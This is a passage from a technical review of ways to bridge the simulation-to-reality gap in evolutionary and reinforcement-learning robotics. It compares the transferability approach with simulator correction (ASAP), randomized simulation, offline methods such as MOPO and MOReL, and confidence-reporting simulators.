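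Koos and colleagues compare this to an injury. A patient can usually tell which movements will hurt, but needs a doctor to find the cause. They also say that most people could guess whether a gait would work on the real robot by watching it in simulation, but not from a list of its parameters. The surrogate has the same advantage because it works from the simulated behavior.

Repair can also waste tests on errors that don't matter. Koos and colleagues object that the self-model method tries to model the entire body, including parts that are irrelevant to the task. They also cite other studies in which accurate models took many tests: about 240 for a six-legged robot, about 400 for a robot arm, and, based on preliminary results, probably thousands to identify eight parameters of a humanoid.

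These figures are for learning all or a large part of a model from the robot. If only one or two numbers in the simulator are wrong, correcting them can take very little data, as it did for the simulated pendulum in Rizvi and Tomar (2026).

Methods also differ in how much data they get from each test, which a count of tests doesn't show. The transferability approach gets one disparity per robot test, so its surrogate learns from 25 numbers after 25 tests. Repair may have more to learn, but it can also get more data from each test. Each test of the six-legged robot has 100 time steps, so a method that learned a correction for each step would get 2,500 examples from the same 25 tests, if the robot's sensors recorded enough at each step. Neighboring steps are similar, so these examples are worth less than 2,500 separate measurements, but they still contain far more information than 25 disparities.

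A corrected simulator is also easier to reuse. One that models slipping properly can help with climbing and turning as well as walking. A surrogate that has learned to reject certain forward gaits is of little use for other tasks, so the search may need new robot tests for each one.

The argument for avoidance is weakest where no simple rule separates good transfers from bad ones. In the repertoire experiment, some regions where the surrogate predicted poor transfer were far away or hard to reach, as expected, but others lay in the middle of the robot's reachable area. Cully and Mouret explain that the robot tests there had not given the algorithm enough information to find controllers that transfer. After 60 tests, the repertoires held a median of 375 controllers, and the surrogate predicted an error below 15 cm for a median of 217. For roughly four in ten controllers, it predicted a larger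 error, and the method had not found a replacement.

Avoiding the simulator's errors also can't help if it is wrong about every useful behavior. Koos and colleagues accept this when they advise updating the self-model after severe damage. With the budgets in their study, an update followed by T-Resilience would take 50 robot tests and about four and a half hours, unless the two stages shared their tests. Learning where a simulator fails therefore takes less effort than repairing it only while it still models enough good behaviors accurately.

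### What newer methods do with robot data

*ASAP* (2025), a method for teaching humanoid robots agile whole-body movements, chooses repair. It records the real robot's movements and commands, then replays the commands in the simulator. The simulated robot drifts away from the recording, much as it does when the transferability approach measures disparity. *ASAP* uses the difference to train a second model, which adjusts each command until the simulated robot follows the recorded movement. With $s$ for the robot's current state, $a$ for the recorded command and $c$ for the learned correction, the next state is

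$$s_{\text{next}} = S(s,\ a + c).$$

The original simulator, $S$, stays the same and only receives a different command. For example, if the real ankle motor is weaker than the simulated one, the same command moves the simulated ankle too far, so the model learns to reduce the command.

The correction model learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying corrections and keeping those that earn a higher reward. The reward rises when the simulated body matches the recorded positions, rotations and speeds, and falls when the corrections are large or change abruptly.

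*ASAP* tries to correct the simulator's errors, whereas the transferability approach steers the search away from movements that the simulator gets wrong. Correction suits agile movements, because a search that avoided everything fast and unstable would have few of them left to choose from. But the correction can act only through the motors. While a robot is in the air after a jump, no motor command can change the path of its center of mass, so the model can't reproduce the effect of a gust of wind that pushes the real robot sideways. Mouret and colleagues had already raised a similar objection to automatic simulator repair in general.

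The two methods also need different data from the robot. For the six-legged robot, T-Resilience needed only the distance covered in each test. *ASAP* needs the state of the whole body at every time step, which requires better sensors. The recorded movements must also be close enough to those the robot will learn.

Training across randomized simulators, the modern form of Jakobi's noise method, needs no robot data. Evaluating each candidate in ten variants takes ten times as many simulations, which matters less every year, but someone still has to decide what to vary and how far off friction or motor strength might be. This method favors behaviors that tolerate the simulator's errors, while the transferability approach avoids behaviors that the simulator models poorly. Both can rule out the same behaviors, because a gait that depends on one exact value of friction will do badly in most of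 the variants, so training will discard it without a robot test.

Reinforcement learning researchers arrived at something closer to the transferability approach in 2020, with two methods called MOPO and MOReL. Both learn a model of a system from a fixed set of recorded data, then train a controller inside the model. Like any simulator, the model has errors that the controller can exploit, mostly in situations that the data don't cover. MOPO therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward $r$ at every step:

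$$\tilde r(s, a) = r(s, a) - \lambda\, u(s, a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's uncertainty about the effect of command $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. MOReL instead trains several models and ends the simulated run with a very low reward when their predictions of what comes next differ by more than a set limit.

These methods share the central idea of the transferability approach, that a search should stay where its model can be trusted. But MOPO uses the kind of weighted score that the transferability approach was built to avoid, with a weight to set before training. A more important difference is that disparity is an error observed on a robot, while uncertainty comes from the models themselves. Several models trained on the same data may all make the same wrong prediction. However, uncertainty is available at every step, so training can penalize one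 risky moment in a long run without rejecting the rest.

The main experiments in MOPO and MOReL also used far more data, around a million recorded steps from simulated robots, compared with 2,500 steps in a run of T-Resilience. They needed more because they had to learn the physics from the data, while T-Resilience started with a physics engine.

### Soft, flapping and living robots

Researchers have also applied the transferability approach to robots that are much harder to simulate than rigid ones. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (Howison, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) reviews work on soft-bodied robots and presents the approach as one way to get more out of existing simulators. It describes a flapping-robot study that combined simulated and real experiments, a few at a time, to measure the disparity between simulation and reality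 across the range of possible designs. Flapping dynamics are notoriously hard to model, so repairing the simulator would be difficult.

Another project in the review designed robots made of living tissue. The researchers first added noise to each simulated robot's control system and kept the designs that still worked. They then compared those designs with the physical robots and used the results to constrain further designs in the simulation. This combines tolerance with avoidance, but it uses what the researchers learned about transfer as a constraint, not as an objective that competes with fitness.

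For these robots, the search often designs the body as well as the controller, so a test may require someone to build a new robot. That makes each test much more expensive and strengthens the case for a method that needs few tests. Howison and colleagues also describe automated assembly and modular robots that researchers can quickly rearrange. Both weaken that case, because learning real fitness directly becomes more practical if a machine can build and test hundreds of designs.

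They add that, with transferability methods in general, the simulator's accuracy still limits which designs the search can deliver. A design that the simulator models badly may provide useful data, but the search can't return it as the result.

Researchers still study how to learn the mismatch between simulation and reality, but recent methods use it for other purposes. *ASAP* learns a correction to remove the mismatch. The neural network of Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) estimates the size of the mismatch with a formal guarantee. The robot experiments of 2010 to 2013 treated predicted disparity as a separate objective in an evolutionary search, which neither of these recent methods does.

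### Simulators that report their own confidence

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis doubt that any simulator will ever be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to close the reality gap. In 2017 they proposed a simulator that returns each behavior's fitness along with a confidence score for that fitness. An evolutionary algorithm could then avoid behaviors with low confidence scores from the first generation, before any test on the robot. The transferability approach learns this confidence for one robot and one task, whereas the proposed simulator would have it built in.

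One way to get it is the repeated simulation under varied conditions mentioned earlier. In this invented example, two gaits run with five values of friction:

| Gait | Distances (mm) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1,300, 1,250, 400, 200, 150 | 660 | 509 |
| Steady | 900, 880, 870, 910, 890 | 890 | 14 |

In a single simulation with the first friction value, the fast gait would beat the steady one by 400 mm. The five simulations together favor the steady gait and show that the fast gait's score is unreliable. Using five simulations per behavior brings the total to 500,000 for a search the size of T-Resilience's, but requires no robot tests. Also running the behavior in a second physics engine would catch some errors common to all five simulations, as long as the second engine doesn't have them too.

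Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis also suggest a public database in which users of a simulator record what it predicted and what their robots did. Each robot test would then help everyone who uses that simulator, and a new project could start with thousands of measurements of disparity instead of one. They note that this requires enough people to use the same simulator. Those people would also have to describe behaviors in the same way, and a mismatch on one robot would have to predict mismatches on others. This last condition is plausible for errors like unrealistic bouncing, which comes from the physics engine, but much less so for errors caused by a loose joint in one leg.

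A simulator learned entirely from robot data can provide a direct measure of its uncertainty, which is high wherever data is scarce, so it needs no separate surrogate for this. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis had already built one for learning controllers from few trials. However, such a simulator lacks the built-in physics that made it possible to complete the quadruped search with only 11 tests.
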